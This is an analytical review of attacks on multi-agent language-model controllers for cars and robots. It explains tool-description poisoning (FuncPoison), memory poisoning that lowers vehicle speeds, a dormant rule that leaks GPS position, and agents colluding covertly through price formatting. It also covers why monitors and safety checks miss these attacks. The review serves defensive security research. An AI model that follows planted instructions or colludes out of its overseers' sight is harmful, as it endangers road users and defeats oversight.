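# Security of multi-agent language-model controllers in autonomous driving and other safety-critical systems

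## How language-model agents are arranged to control a vehicle or machine

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, which is called its prompt. An LLM agent is an LLM with a role, inputs and often tools. Other software reads the agent's output and acts on it, for example by looking up a record, running an object detector or starting a motor. In a multi-agent LLM controller, several agents divide the work of perceiving, remembering, reasoning and planning. Research groups have built experimental controllers of this kind for cars, robots and industrial equipment.

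Driving software traditionally has three stages, each passing numbers to the next. Perception locates the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will move, and planning computes a path that avoids them. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2023) argued in *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving* that this numerical format leaves out much of what human drivers know. For example, a driver who sees a ball bounce onto the road expects a child to follow it, but a planner that reacts only to detected objects keeps going until the child appears. They converted the numbers into text so that a language model could weigh them together with traffic rules and past experience.

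That remedy creates a security risk. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) point out in *When Prompts Control Robots* that any LLM agent that takes in data from its surroundings processes untrusted text in the same context as its task instructions. A component that can add text to the prompt can therefore influence the decision, whatever its intended function.

### One planning cycle of Agent-Driver

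Mao and colleagues built Agent-Driver on this idea. *FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025), a study of attacks on such systems, describes it as four agents, one each for perception, memory, reasoning and planning.

Each cycle starts with four ordinary neural-network modules, which process the sensor data and produce boxes around detected objects, predicted paths, a grid of occupied space, and a map. The language model receives this output only through a function library, a shared list of more than twenty callable tools, each with a text description. The controlling software first prompts the perception agent to decide whether object detection is needed. If the answer is yes, the software gives the agent the names and descriptions of the detection functions, and the agent returns a function call, which is a structured request that names one function and supplies its arguments. Ordinary code runs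 the function and writes the result back into the prompt as text, for instance that object 2 is a car at coordinates (4.36, 9.56) with a given length and width. The software then repeats this exchange for predictions, occupancy and the map.

The perception agent chooses functions by their descriptions alone, without seeing the code. Even in the original, benign system, some descriptions contain instructions. For example, the entry for the function that returns every object in the scene includes "Always avoid using this function if there are other choices". Long and Li built their attack on the library's use as both documentation and a source of instructions.

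In their account the perception result goes both to the planning agent and to the memory agent. The memory has two parts. One holds driving rules as plain text, such as keeping a safe distance from the object ahead, and users can change the rules by typing new ones. The other holds past scenes together with the trajectory that the car drove in each. To find a relevant scene, the software turns the car's current state, its goal and its recent path into a vector Q and compares it with the vectors K of all stored scenes:

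S = Q Λ Kᵀ

Here S is the list of similarity scores and Λ is a diagonal matrix that sets the weight of each component. The software keeps the highest-scoring scenes, and the language model then picks the one it judges most similar. The search returns its best match even if that match is poor. In two worked examples, the retrieved scenes had similarity scores of 0.77 and only 0.45, and both old trajectories went into the prompt as references.

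The reasoning agent combines the perception result with the retrieved rules and scene. It first lists the objects that matter and what each might do, for example a pedestrian whom the car may hit if it holds its speed. It then picks a high-level plan from 31 combinations of manoeuvre and speed, such as moving forward while decelerating. The planning agent receives all of this and writes a trajectory of six points covering the next three seconds. It writes the trajectory as text, which software converts back into numbers.

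One step remains before the car would move. A collision-check function places the car at each of the six points and looks in the occupancy grid for an obstacle within a safety margin. If it finds one, a numerical optimiser replaces the planned trajectory τ̂ with the trajectory τ that minimises

λ₁‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂F_col(τ)

The first term keeps the new path close to the old one, the second pushes it away from obstacles, and the two λ values set the balance. In a version with a tenth of the training data, this step cut the average collision rate from 0.35% to 0.23%. But it is not an independent safeguard. It takes its obstacles from the same occupancy module that informs the plan, so a false occupancy grid would corrupt both the plan and the check. The check is also an entry in the function library, so anyone who could replace functions there could replace it.

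The four agents also share a base model. Mao and colleagues used one version of GPT-3.5 for every step except writing the trajectory, for which they used a copy fine-tuned on human driving. Long and Li describe all four agents as fine-tuned. They also write that only the perception agent uses the library, although the collision check in the original design is a library call too. These discrepancies are small, but a reader needs both the original paper and the attack study to work out which agents a corrupted library would affect.

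### Three other arrangements

Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentThink*, trained a single vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to alternate between reasoning and tool use. At each reasoning step, the model receives the image, the task and all earlier steps. It outputs a tool name, a sub-question, a flag for whether it is uncertain, an answer if it has one, and a choice to continue or conclude. The tool library follows Agent-Driver's and adds image tools, including a depth estimator and a detector that accepts object names in free text. Training raised the accuracy of final answers from 37.81% to 71.35% on a benchmark of questions about driving scenes, which does not test vehicle control.

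In AgentThink, each step depends on the steps before it. If a tool returns a false result in the second step, that result stays in the prompt for every later step. While preparing the training data, the researchers had another language model check the worked examples for factual and logical errors, but this check does not protect against false tool results during driving.

Newer driving models extend this pattern. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) uses a tool library of 27 functions and treats an empty detection as inconclusive rather than as proof that the object is absent. AD-Memo, the model presented in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026), writes notes while it drives and uses them as input later. The paper reports that other models can use these notes too. A wrong note could therefore persist and reach a model that never saw the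 scene.

The second alternative spreads the agents over several vehicles. Engineers use V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything, for communication between a vehicle and other vehicles or roadside equipment. Older V2X systems send sensor data, intermediate results of neural networks or lists of detected objects. Some recent ones send sentences. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoop*, set out the scheme formally. Vehicle i turns its recent observations oᵢ into a text rᵢ and adds its position, speed and heading sᵢ to form a message lᵢ = (rᵢ, sᵢ). Its action is then

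aᵢ = Dᵢ(oᵢ, lᵢ, {Tⱼᵢ(lⱼ) : j ≠ i})

where Dᵢ is the part of the controller that decides and Tⱼᵢ converts a message from vehicle j to the viewpoint of vehicle i. The text has four parts: a description of the scene, the objects in it, the vehicle's target, and its intention.

The conversion T matters because a car on the sender's left may be on the receiver's right. Gao and colleagues use one agent to turn a phrase into an object, a distance, an angle and a confidence value. A geometric calculation then adjusts the numbers, and another agent rewrites the sentence from the receiver's point of view. The message therefore passes through two more language-model steps before the receiving vehicle reads it.

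These vehicles drive much better when they exchange messages. In 32 critical scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator, with no attacker present, the average driving score (route progress reduced by penalties for collisions and other infractions) was 55.94% with messages and 34.72% without. Switching the channel off would protect a vehicle from its neighbours' false messages, but it is an unattractive defence because the vehicle would drive worse.

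Designs for cooperative driving differ in which agents communicate with each other. *CoopReflect* (2025) lets vehicles learn useful messages by trial and error. In *AgentsCoDriver* (2024), the driving agent, an evaluator and a "reflector" all store information in the memory that later decisions draw on. The survey *Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving Systems with Large Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes systems in which vehicles post to and read from a shared message pool. Other designs use a central model instead of an exchange between equals. In V2V-LLM, which *LLM-Assisted Coalition Formation for Cooperative Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses as a predecessor, one model reasons over data from several cars. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) covers a system in which a central LLM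 settles conflicts between vehicles and safety checks then filter its decisions.

LLaMAR, a planner for teams of household and rescue robots by Nayak, Morrison Orozco and colleagues (2024), has the most centralized control. It runs four language-model modules in sequence. If the instruction is to put the groceries in the fridge, the Planner proposes subtasks such as carrying the tomato there. The Actor assigns an action to every robot, for example having one pick up the tomato while another walks to the lettuce. If the tomato is out of reach, the Corrector suggests moving closer first, and the Verifier determines which subtasks are complete. All four modules use the instruction, the observations of all robots, and a shared text memory. Because the model's output is free-form text, a smaller language model matches it to the nearest action that the robots can perform.

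Nagaraja and colleagues later tested the security of this design. The code they used omits the Corrector, and they replaced the original model, which was no longer available, with GPT-4o-mini. By default, the Actor makes a single call to the language model, with a prompt that contains what every robot sees, and the reply contains one action for each robot. Text that enters through one robot's camera is therefore in the prompt the model uses to choose the other robots' actions.

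### What the agents share

A shared resource here is anything that several agents depend on: a function library, a memory, a prompt, a message channel or an underlying model. The table lists the main ones in the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Shared resource | Who can write to it | Who reads it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | Function library with its descriptions | Developers and suppliers of the library | Perception agent; the others through its results | No check on the descriptions |
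| Agent-Driver | Memory of rules and past scenes | Developers, users, drivers who add demonstrations | Reasoning and planning agents | A ranking by similarity |
| AgentThink | Tool library and chain of earlier steps | Library developers; the model itself | Every later step | The model's own flag for uncertainty |
| Language-based cooperative driving | Messages between vehicles | Every vehicle in radio range | The deciding part of each receiving vehicle | Nothing in the basic scheme; SafeCoop adds checks |
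| LLaMAR | Prompt with task, observations, memory and subtasks | The person who sets the task, each robot's perception, the modules themselves | All language-model modules | The Verifier, for completed subtasks only |

Most of the entries in the last column do not test whether the content is genuine. The similarity ranking in Agent-Driver finds the stored scene that best fits the present one, and a forged scene could fit very well. LLaMAR's Verifier checks whether the lettuce has reached the fridge, but not where an instruction came from. Nagaraja and colleagues note that its judgements can also be hallucinations, meaning fluent but false output.

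The column on write access also groups together attacks that differ greatly in effort and likely culprit, since they all count as writing to a shared resource. For the function library, Long and Li assume an attacker who has compromised an outside supplier of software tools and can edit descriptions but cannot change the models or their prompts. For LLaMAR, the attacker might need only a printed notice on a kitchen counter, if the robot can read text.

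A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted to a more trusted part of a system, and where the receiving side is expected to check it. The four arrangements have such boundaries in principle, for example between the library and the perception agent or between one car and the next, but the basic designs mostly let data through unchecked. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, propose a stricter layout in which trust boundaries define which inputs each agent may rely on and authority boundaries define what each agent may do. One agent interprets the wishes of the driver or passenger and another proposes manoeuvres, but neither can command the brakes or steering.

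Eslami and Yu place a deterministic safety check between the agents and the vehicle's control system. This fixed, rule-based component tests each proposed action against collision distances, acceleration limits, the shape of the road and traffic law, then accepts, rejects or replaces it. It contains no language model and keeps no memory. Agent-Driver's collision check also works without a language model, but it belongs to the same library as the tools it is meant to back up, whereas Eslami and Yu's check is designed to be outside the agents' reach.

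### How loosely researchers use "multi-agent"

Researchers have no agreed test for when a controller has several agents. Wu and colleagues list Agent-Driver as a single-agent system and reserve "multi-agent" for systems in which vehicles, roadside equipment or assisting programs communicate with one another. Long and Li call Agent-Driver a representative multi-agent architecture because they count each stage as an agent. Neither usage is wrong, but the stages run in a fixed order and mostly use one model, so the system is more like a single program that prompts itself repeatedly than a team.

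AgentThink's developers trained it as a single model. Long and Li state that they refactored it for their experiments into a chain of alternating thinking agents and function agents. Their results therefore apply to this multi-agent version and do not show whether the original model would react the same way.

LLaMAR uses "agent" in yet another sense, to mean a robot, with names such as Alice and Bob. One set of central modules does the reasoning for all the robots, so adding a robot adds a body and a camera but no separate decision-maker that might reject a strange order.

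If four stages of a pipeline use the same model and accept one another's output as fact, an error in the first stage may pass through the others unchecked. The term "multi-agent" can be misleading here because it suggests independent checks, like four engineers each reviewing a plan. For a security analysis, what the agents have in common is more informative than how many there are, whether Agent-Driver is counted as one agent or four.

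### Accidents and attacks

Safety engineering traditionally deals with accidental failures, and security with deliberate ones. Agent-Driver's detector sometimes misjudges which way a large vehicle such as a bus is facing. Mao and colleagues show one scene in which this error led to an overly cautious turn and another in which the car planned to accelerate where it should have slowed down. These errors were accidental, but an attacker who could make the detection function return a false heading might produce the same trajectories on purpose.

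An accidental error and an attack could have the same physical result, but they call for different reasoning. Engineers can estimate how often a detector misjudges a bus and design for that rate. An attacker chooses when to act, can repeat the attack, and will look for the one component whose failure affects all the others. The false data also takes a different form. Agent-Driver's developers tested its stability by counting trajectories that contained anything other than numbers. They found none in 6,019 validation scenes, even when they trained the planner on only 1% of the data. This is good evidence against garbled output, but a malicious trajectory would consist of valid numbers and pass the same test. Likewise, treating an empty detection as inconclusive helps when a detector misses a pedestrian, but does little against a tool that reports an obstacle where there is none.

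Two families of attack recur in the literature on these systems. Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model takes as an instruction. It is direct if the attacker places the text in the task, for example by tampering with a queue of orders, and indirect if the text is in data that the model reads, such as a sign in a camera image. Poisoning means planting false or malicious content in the training data, memory or function library that the system later relies on. The families overlap. A poisoned function description works because the perception agent reads and follows it, and Long and Li accept that their method is in effect a deeper variant of prompt injection. Poisoning adds persistence, because the attacker writes an entry once and the system reads it again in every cycle.

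Studies usually report an attack's success rate, the share of trials that met the study's own criterion, and these criteria vary widely. Long and Li count an attack on a driving scene as successful if the planned path hits something or strays from the human driver's path by more than a set distance. Nagaraja and colleagues instead measure the fraction of the attacker's listed actions that the robots completed, so breaking one of two objects scores 0.50. The same percentage would therefore describe different events in the two studies.

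### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

How well a result applies to real driving also depends on whether the system's decisions affected what happened next in the test. In an open-loop test, researchers feed the system recorded data and compare its plan with what the human driver did. The system's decisions don't change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the simulated or real surroundings that it perceives next, so a small error can grow, or the system can detect it and recover.

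Mao and colleagues compared Agent-Driver with a competing planner, VAD, on recorded scenes and in closed-loop driving, and the rankings differed. On nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, Agent-Driver had a lower average collision rate (0.09% against 0.14%), and the two planners were equally close to the human path. In closed-loop driving on ten CARLA routes, Agent-Driver completed slightly more of each route (91.37% against 87.26%) but had a lower driving score (57.33 against 64.29). A planner that looks safer on recordings can incur more penalties when its decisions affect what happens next.

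The same paper also reports results on recorded data for a version of the planner that received only the car's own state and no information about other road users. Its average collision rate was 0.32%, compared with 0.31% for UniAD, an established system that does perceive its surroundings. Over three seconds of recorded driving, the car's present motion predicts so much that a planner can score well without information about other road users. An attack that corrupts perception may therefore look weaker in such an open-loop test than it would on a road. It may also look stronger, because the car never gets a chance to correct itself, and open-loop results alone cannot show which is the case.

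Some experiments combine open-loop and closed-loop methods. AD-Memo's model was trained on recorded driving states but read notes it had written itself, so the loop was closed for memory but open for motion. Closed-loop simulation also omits some real driving conditions, most importantly the time models take to respond. In the SafeCoop experiments, the simulator waited at every step until all models had answered, whereas real traffic keeps moving. Mao and colleagues could not measure how long Agent-Driver takes to decide because they accessed its models through OpenAI's online service, and they left open whether it is fast enough to drive a car.

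## Threat analyses made from the architecture

Security engineers can use threat modelling to look for attacks on a system before it is built. They diagram its components and the data that passes between them, then ask at each point what an attacker could change and what would follow. The method needs few resources and can cover parts of a design that nobody has tested. Its findings are arguments about what could happen, and they depend on how accurate the diagram is.

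Threat analyses of LLM agents often start from *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat catalogue from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers. Version 1.1, from December 2025, has seventeen entries.

| Threat | What happens |
|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false data in an agent's short-term or long-term memory |
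| T2 Tool misuse | An attacker tricks an agent into misusing tools that it has permission to use |
| T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits weak permissions to act with more authority |
| T4 Resource overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or outside services |
| T5 Cascading hallucinations | Invented information spreads from step to step or from agent to agent |
| T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker redirects an agent's goals or plans |
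| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | An agent pursues its goal by harmful or forbidden means, with or without an attacker |
| T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Poor logs make it impossible to trace an action to its origin |
| T9 Identity spoofing | An attacker poses as a trusted user or agent |
| T10 Overwhelming the human in the loop | A flood of requests wears down the human supervisor |
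| T11 Unexpected remote code execution | An attacker gets an agent to produce or run malicious code |
| T12 Agent communication poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents |
| T13 Rogue agents | A malicious or compromised agent works inside the system |
| T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits the way agents delegate tasks to and trust one another |
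| T15 Human manipulation | An attacker uses an agent to mislead a person who trusts it |
| T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in the protocols that connect agents and tools |
| T17 Supply chain compromise | An attacker tampers with a model, library or tool before it reaches the system |

The entries overlap, since a false memory can change an agent's goal and the changed goal can lead it to misuse a tool. Most of the examples come from business software, such as a travel-booking agent whose poisoned memory lists chartered flights as free. But one OWASP scenario for protocol abuse involves misleading descriptions in a shared tool registry, which another agent accepts. This is close to Long and Li's attack on driving systems through the function library.

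OWASP published a shorter list in the same month. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) says that the risks it lists are not theoretical, and it names real incidents or published exploits for six of the ten entries. All six concern software products such as office assistants and coding tools. It names no case for the two entries most specific to multi-agent systems, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures.

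### A personal agent, a driving agent and a safety check

Eslami and Yu applied the first fifteen threats to a vehicle. Their design uses two agents and the deterministic safety check, so that no single component can interpret a user's wish, plan a manoeuvre and authorise it. The Personal Agent talks with the driver or passenger, remembers preferences between trips and can query outside services such as map servers and charging stations. It outputs a description of what the user wants and never proposes a manoeuvre. The Driving Strategy Agent combines this description with summaries from the perception software, V2X messages and traffic rules, and proposes a lane change, a following distance or a route. The safety check then approves the proposal, asks for a revision or substitutes a more cautious action.

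Eslami and Yu left out two agents that other designs include. They argue that an orchestrator, which assigns tasks to the other agents, would give attackers another target without making the system more secure. They leave the second agent, a safety monitor that reasons about anomalies, to later research.

The analysis describes where each of the fifteen attacks enters and how it would travel. The entry points range from a forged identity to a flood of confirmation requests, but in nearly every case the Driving Strategy Agent makes a coherent plan from a false premise, and the safety check passes the plan because it breaks no physical or legal limit. This finding is the most solid part of the analysis because it follows from the design. The check has no record of the user's original request, so it cannot detect that a plan departs from it.

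In their first attack chain, for example, an attacker inserts subtle cues about the user's preferences into the Personal Agent's long-term memory. Over later trips, the agent derives a distorted intent from these cues. The Driving Strategy Agent then optimises for that intent and produces a plan that is physically safe but not what the user wanted.

The paper also includes a small trial of this chain using Llama 3.1. Eslami and Yu added one sentence to the Personal Agent's memory, saying that the vehicle should not exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal issues. Across eight driving scenarios, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h, even when the driver was in a hurry, and the safety check approved all of the new speeds. Some of them were above the planted limit, so the model apparently treated the sentence as a reason for caution and not as a fixed cap.

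In a second trial, the false information came from roadside equipment and bypassed the Personal Agent. One example was a false notice that maintenance work had reduced the speed limit from 80 to 40 km/h. The target speed dropped sharply in four scenarios, including from about 90 to 36 km/h in one highway scenario and from 45 to 9 km/h on a residential road.

Eslami and Yu call these speeds physically safe because they are within the check's limits. Whether 36 km/h is safe on a highway depends on the traffic behind, but the trials compared target speeds without simulating traffic. Some of these "safe but wrong" plans may therefore be unsafe. A later section covers whether a better-designed check could catch them.

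Other chains in the paper start outside the agents. In one, an attacker with a forged identity sends false traffic warnings, and the car takes a needless detour. In another, a manipulated road sign or a false lidar echo (lidar measures distance with laser light) produces a consistent but wrong summary of the scene, and each reasoning step increases confidence in the error. Here the attacker only needs to corrupt the summary the agents rely on, without touching the agents themselves.

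The analysis assumes that the two agents are cleanly separated. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that in practice the agents may share resources or hardware, which can create hidden dependencies that their model of roles does not capture. Such dependencies are normal in Agent-Driver, where most stages use one base model and accept one another's output. The analysis is therefore weakest on the shared components that matter most in existing designs.

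### Testing the severity score

Eslami and Yu also rated how serious each threat is. They used four dimensions: safety impact (SI), the difficulty of detecting the attack (SD), persistence (P), and semantic misalignment (SM), meaning how far the attack distorts goals or intent. Each rating is Low, Medium, High or Critical, which count as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The severity is the sum:

Severity = SI + SD + P + SM

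A total of 4–7 is Low, 8–10 Medium, 11–13 High and 14–16 Critical. They repeated the exercise for six contexts, combining manual or autonomous driving with low, medium or high agency. Agency here means how independently the agents remember, plan and use tools. In manual driving with low agency, all fifteen threats are in the Low band. In autonomous driving with high agency, ten are Critical, four are High and one, overwhelming the human in the loop, is Low.

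The formula can rate a dangerous attack below one that has little effect on safety. For example, an attack might make the car brake hard at random on a motorway, but be noticed by everyone at once and removed by a restart. With a Critical safety impact and three other ratings of Low, it would total 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, which is Low. Another attack might plant an undetectable and irremovable preference for one chain of petrol stations. With a Low safety impact and three Critical ratings, it would total 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, which is High.

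A threat with Critical safety impact can have any total from 7 to 16 and so fall into any of the four bands. In the published tables, every such threat is rated at least High. But an engineer who applied the formula to a new system could rank a lethal attack below one that is only a nuisance. Requiring the band to be at least as high as the safety rating would prevent this.

Adding the ratings also assumes that the step from Low to Medium is as large as the step from High to Critical, which the scale doesn't support because it only gives an order. The totals often fail to rank the threats at all. In autonomous driving with medium agency, ten of the fifteen threats have the same four High ratings and therefore the same total, 12.

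Eslami and Yu's tables don't support their conclusion that autonomous operation amplifies every category of threat. Human manipulation scores the same in manual and autonomous driving at all three levels of agency. The score for overwhelming the human in the loop drops from 8 to 7 in autonomous driving at medium and high agency, which makes sense if an autonomous car depends less on human confirmation.

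The ratings are Eslami and Yu's own judgement, and other experts might well rate the threats differently. It is also unclear whether the safety rating applies before or after the safety check. They rate the safety impact of memory poisoning as Critical in the most autonomous context, but their attack chain ends in a plan they call physically safe.

The score also omits how likely or difficult an attack is and what defences are already in place. AIVSS, OWASP's separate scoring system for agent risks, includes a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. Eslami and Yu's sum is better read as a record of which threats worried them than as a measurement of risk.

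### AgentHeLLM: separating the harm from the route

*Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan et al., 2026), by a team from BMW Group Research and the Technical University of Munich, analyses in-car voice assistants. These assistants converse with the driver, remember preferences and operate the climate control, windows and lights. They do not drive the car, but they can distract the driver.

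Such assistants are also beginning to exchange messages with outside agents, for instance to reserve a table at a restaurant, using protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent (A2A). A2A verifies the sender of a message but leaves the receiver to judge the content. It also does not mark whether an instruction came from a human or another agent, so both reach the receiving model with the same authority.

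Stappen and colleagues object that lists such as OWASP's mix up what an attacker does with what the victim suffers. "Memory poisoning" names a method and a component but no harm. The same attack could leak the car's location, frighten the driver with alarming messages or bias the assistant's recommendations, so an engineer who has checked memory poisoning off the list can't tell whether she has considered all three harms.

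Stappen and colleagues count ten categories and cite "Sensitive Information Disclosure" as a category named after a consequence, but the current list, version 1.1, has seventeen entries and none with that title. Their objection still applies because untraceability, for example, is a weakness in record-keeping rather than an attack.

Their framework, AgentHeLLM (short for Agent Hazard Exploration for LLM Assistants), therefore keeps two inventories. Automotive cybersecurity standards already require a similar separation. The first inventory covers assets, meaning what can be harmed. For the driver and passengers there are seven, drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

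- life and bodily health
- mental and emotional well-being
- privacy and personal data
- knowledge, thought and belief
- material and economic resources
- reputation and dignity
- social relationships and trust

The framework also covers other potential victims, including the user's contacts, other road users and the manufacturer.

Starting the analysis from people reveals harms that are easy to miss when working from a list of components. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant gets stuck in a reasoning loop and keeps asking the driver questions on a highway. This distracts the driver without leaking any data. Stappen and colleagues cite earlier research in which distraction lasted up to 27 seconds after a voice interaction ended.

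The second inventory covers attack paths, which the framework represents as a graph. Its nodes are either actors, such as the assistant, the driver or an outside agent, or data sources, such as a memory, a calendar or a message inbox. Four kinds of connection link the nodes. An actor can read from a data source, write to it, start a conversation with another actor, or respond in a conversation that the other started.

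On this graph, a poison path is the route by which malicious content reaches the victim. A trigger path is the series of actions that makes a component open a channel or read the content. The distinction matters for language models because planted text has no effect until some step loads it into the prompt.

One of the paper's examples is a rule, hidden in the assistant's memory, to send the GPS position to a given address when the temperature exceeds 25 °C. Suppose the attacker controls a restaurant's booking agent that can reply to messages but not start a conversation. A driver who asks for a table unknowingly provides the first trigger by causing the assistant to contact the agent. The agent's reply contains the rule, worded as a preference worth remembering, and the assistant writes it to long-term memory, where it stays dormant until the temperature condition is met.

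The rule needs a second trigger, because it cannot act until the assistant reads its memory again. If the assistant does not do this by itself, the attacker needs another message that prompts a look-up. Once the rule has been read, the assistant sends out the car's position on the next warm day. This harms the owner's privacy, but the same route could also carry a rule that runs the heating or air conditioning at full power until the battery is empty, which harms the owner's material resources. Keeping the two inventories separate is useful in practice because one route can harm different assets.

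Attack paths can also include people. In another example, a manipulated WhatsApp message leads the driver to give the assistant a harmful command. The command then has the driver's authority, although its content came from the attacker.

### How the search tool finds an attack

Stappen and colleagues built an open-source tool that searches such graphs. The user draws the system, marks the attacker and the asset, and receives a list of attack paths ranked by cost. The cost of one step is

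Cost(step) = Cost(push) + Cost(activation trigger) + Cost(consumption trigger)

The push is the action that moves the poison forward, such as writing to a memory. The activation trigger opens a closed channel, and the consumption trigger makes the victim read what the attacker planted. Either trigger may be unnecessary, in which case it adds little or nothing.

The tool runs two searches, one inside the other. The main search looks for poison paths with A*, an algorithm that always extends the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Whenever a step needs a trigger, the tool starts a breadth-first search, which tries all chains of one action, then all chains of two, and so on until one works. The length of that chain counts toward the step's cost. Because a trigger path has the same form as a poison path, the paper calls this an "attack within an attack". The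 search allows loops, such as from the attacker to the assistant, into the assistant's memory and back to the assistant, and uses a cost limit to stop them from running forever.

These scores count the actions in an attack, which is a poor measure of its difficulty. The tool treats every connection as equally exploitable, although some models resist injected instructions better than others. The top-ranked path is therefore the shortest, but it may be the least likely to succeed.

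The paper is inconsistent about data that an agent reads on its own schedule. It describes a "watch" setting for such data, with polling for new emails as the example, but then lists periodic email polling among the cases that the tool excludes. Such scheduled reads are important for driving controllers because Agent-Driver searches its memory in every planning cycle. A poisoned scene would become active without a second message once a road situation was similar enough for the search to select it.

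Stappen and colleagues have not yet validated the framework on production systems. They support the two-stage pattern with known vulnerabilities in office and programming software. In EchoLeak, for example, an attacker emails hidden instructions, which have no effect until an ordinary question leads Microsoft 365 Copilot to retrieve the email. This is good evidence that planted text can remain inactive until triggered, but not that a particular car is vulnerable.

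### What the two methods find and miss

The two analyses work in opposite directions. Eslami and Yu start with a list of threats and follow each one through the vehicle, so they can only find what is on the list. None of the fifteen threats in their tables is a compromised supplier or a misleading description in a tool registry; the closest is tool misuse. Someone who assessed Agent-Driver with these tables could easily overlook Long and Li's attack.

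AgentHeLLM would find the path of the attack without needing a name for it, provided an engineer drew the function library as a data source, the supplier as an attacker with write access and the perception agent as a reader. But the graph has no connection for two agents that run on the same underlying model, so it does not show that they fail together if one wording deceives both. Neither method deals properly with this kind of dependency, which has long been a concern of safety engineering.

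Both can show that a route exists, provided the drawing is correct. This is useful before a design is final, when removing a connection is still easy. Neither can estimate how often a model would follow the planted text, how many attackers could reach the entry point, or how far the car's path would change. A route that ends at "life and bodily health" could mean a brief glance away from the road or a fatal crash. Finding no route is weak evidence of safety, because the analysis misses any route that depends on a connection left out of the drawing.

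AgentHeLLM also assumes that the set of agents is fixed. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) instead examines agents with different owners that form a group for one task and then disband. No one has vetted the combination in advance, and no single owner has the full logs. In one scenario, two companies' agents collude through the number of decimals in a price, with 12.450 meaning something different from 12.45, and each message looks normal to the company that checks it.

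Cars from several manufacturers that exchange messages at a junction would be a similar group, and it might exist for only a few seconds, so a fixed diagram cannot list its members. However, Ko and colleagues describe plausible attacks, not observed ones. They say that earlier work provides no evidence for five of the seven challenges and only partial evidence for the other two.

A newer taxonomy, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), sorts 32 families of threats by the part of the system affected, the boundary the attack crosses, the security property it violates and the architecture in which researchers have tested it. The paper also examines 22 experimental studies that released code, data or other materials, of which 16 tested single agents and six tested multi-agent systems. The taxonomy lists only single-agent evidence for tool poisoning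 and for attacks with physical effects.

That gap results partly from how they chose their studies. Long and Li's experiments on multi-agent driving systems are not among the 22, and Baek and colleagues stress that their counts describe the selected studies, not the whole field. Still, the imbalance is a reason not to assume that a result for one agent holds for a group. Their comparison of two multi-agent studies is also a reason not to rank architectures by security, because chains of agents were particularly vulnerable to tampered messages in one study but among the arrangements that leaked less private data in the other.

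Baek and colleagues also distinguish three levels of success for an attack. At the first, the attack changes only the model's response. At the second, it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action. At the third, it causes a verifiable change in the outside system. An attack route on a diagram demonstrates none of these. The lowered target speeds in Eslami and Yu's trials reach the second level. Showing the third would require a real or simulated vehicle that carries out the plan.

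## Attacks tested on recorded driving data

Researchers test whether a planner would act on false data by running the agents on recorded or pre-generated scenes and examining the resulting plans. The most detailed such study of multi-agent LLM controllers is *FuncPoison* (September 2025), in which Long and Li attacked Agent-Driver and their restructured version of AgentThink through the shared function library.

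Both systems used the nuScenes dataset. Long and Li report using over 28,000 scenes for training and 6,000 for validation, but the dataset has only 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. They probably mean key frames, which are single moments within the scenes. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) counts about 40,000 key frames, and *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports 6,019 validation samples.

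### How a tool description takes over the choice

The attacker in this study adds a malicious function to the library. The description explains what the function does and includes a complete example of a call to it, in the structured format the agent must use for its own calls.

Long and Li attribute the effect to the way language models tend to imitate worked examples in their prompts, a tendency developers rely on to teach output formats. The perception agent must reply in a fixed format and chooses a function using only the descriptions, so a ready-made call works like a sample answer, even if another function would suit the task better.

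Training may strengthen a model's tendency to rely on false tools. The original *AgentThink* rewarded its model for tool calls with the expected structure and for using the results coherently. Neither reward penalises the model for relying on a false tool.

To test the explanation, Long and Li compared three kinds of description in Agent-Driver's library:

| Description | How often the agent called the function | Attack success at 3 m |
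|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| Misleading claim about the scene, in prose | 34.5% | 32.8% |
| Example call in the system's own format | 98% | 86.3% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show that the format caused them. The description with the example call also recommends the call in words, whereas the misleading prose contains no recommendation. Long and Li did not test a plain recommendation without the example. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that removes text that looks like a call from descriptions would leave a persuasive sentence in place.

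Once the agent calls the function, the attacker's code returns a false result, such as that the road is clear when it is not. In Agent-Driver, the false result reaches the planning agent both directly and through the memory and reasoning agents. In the restructured AgentThink, a function agent passes the false result to a thinking agent, whose conclusion influences the next function call and the final plan.

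Each of these agents draws a reasonable conclusion from its input, so a monitor that looks for contradictory reasoning or garbled output has nothing to detect.

Long and Li describe their attacker as someone who can only add or change function descriptions, but the false data comes from the function's code, so the attack needs more access than that. An attacker who could rewrite the code of the genuine object detector would not need a persuasive description. Hijacking the model's choice of function therefore matters most for an attacker who can add a new function to the library but cannot alter the trusted ones.

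### What counts as a successful attack

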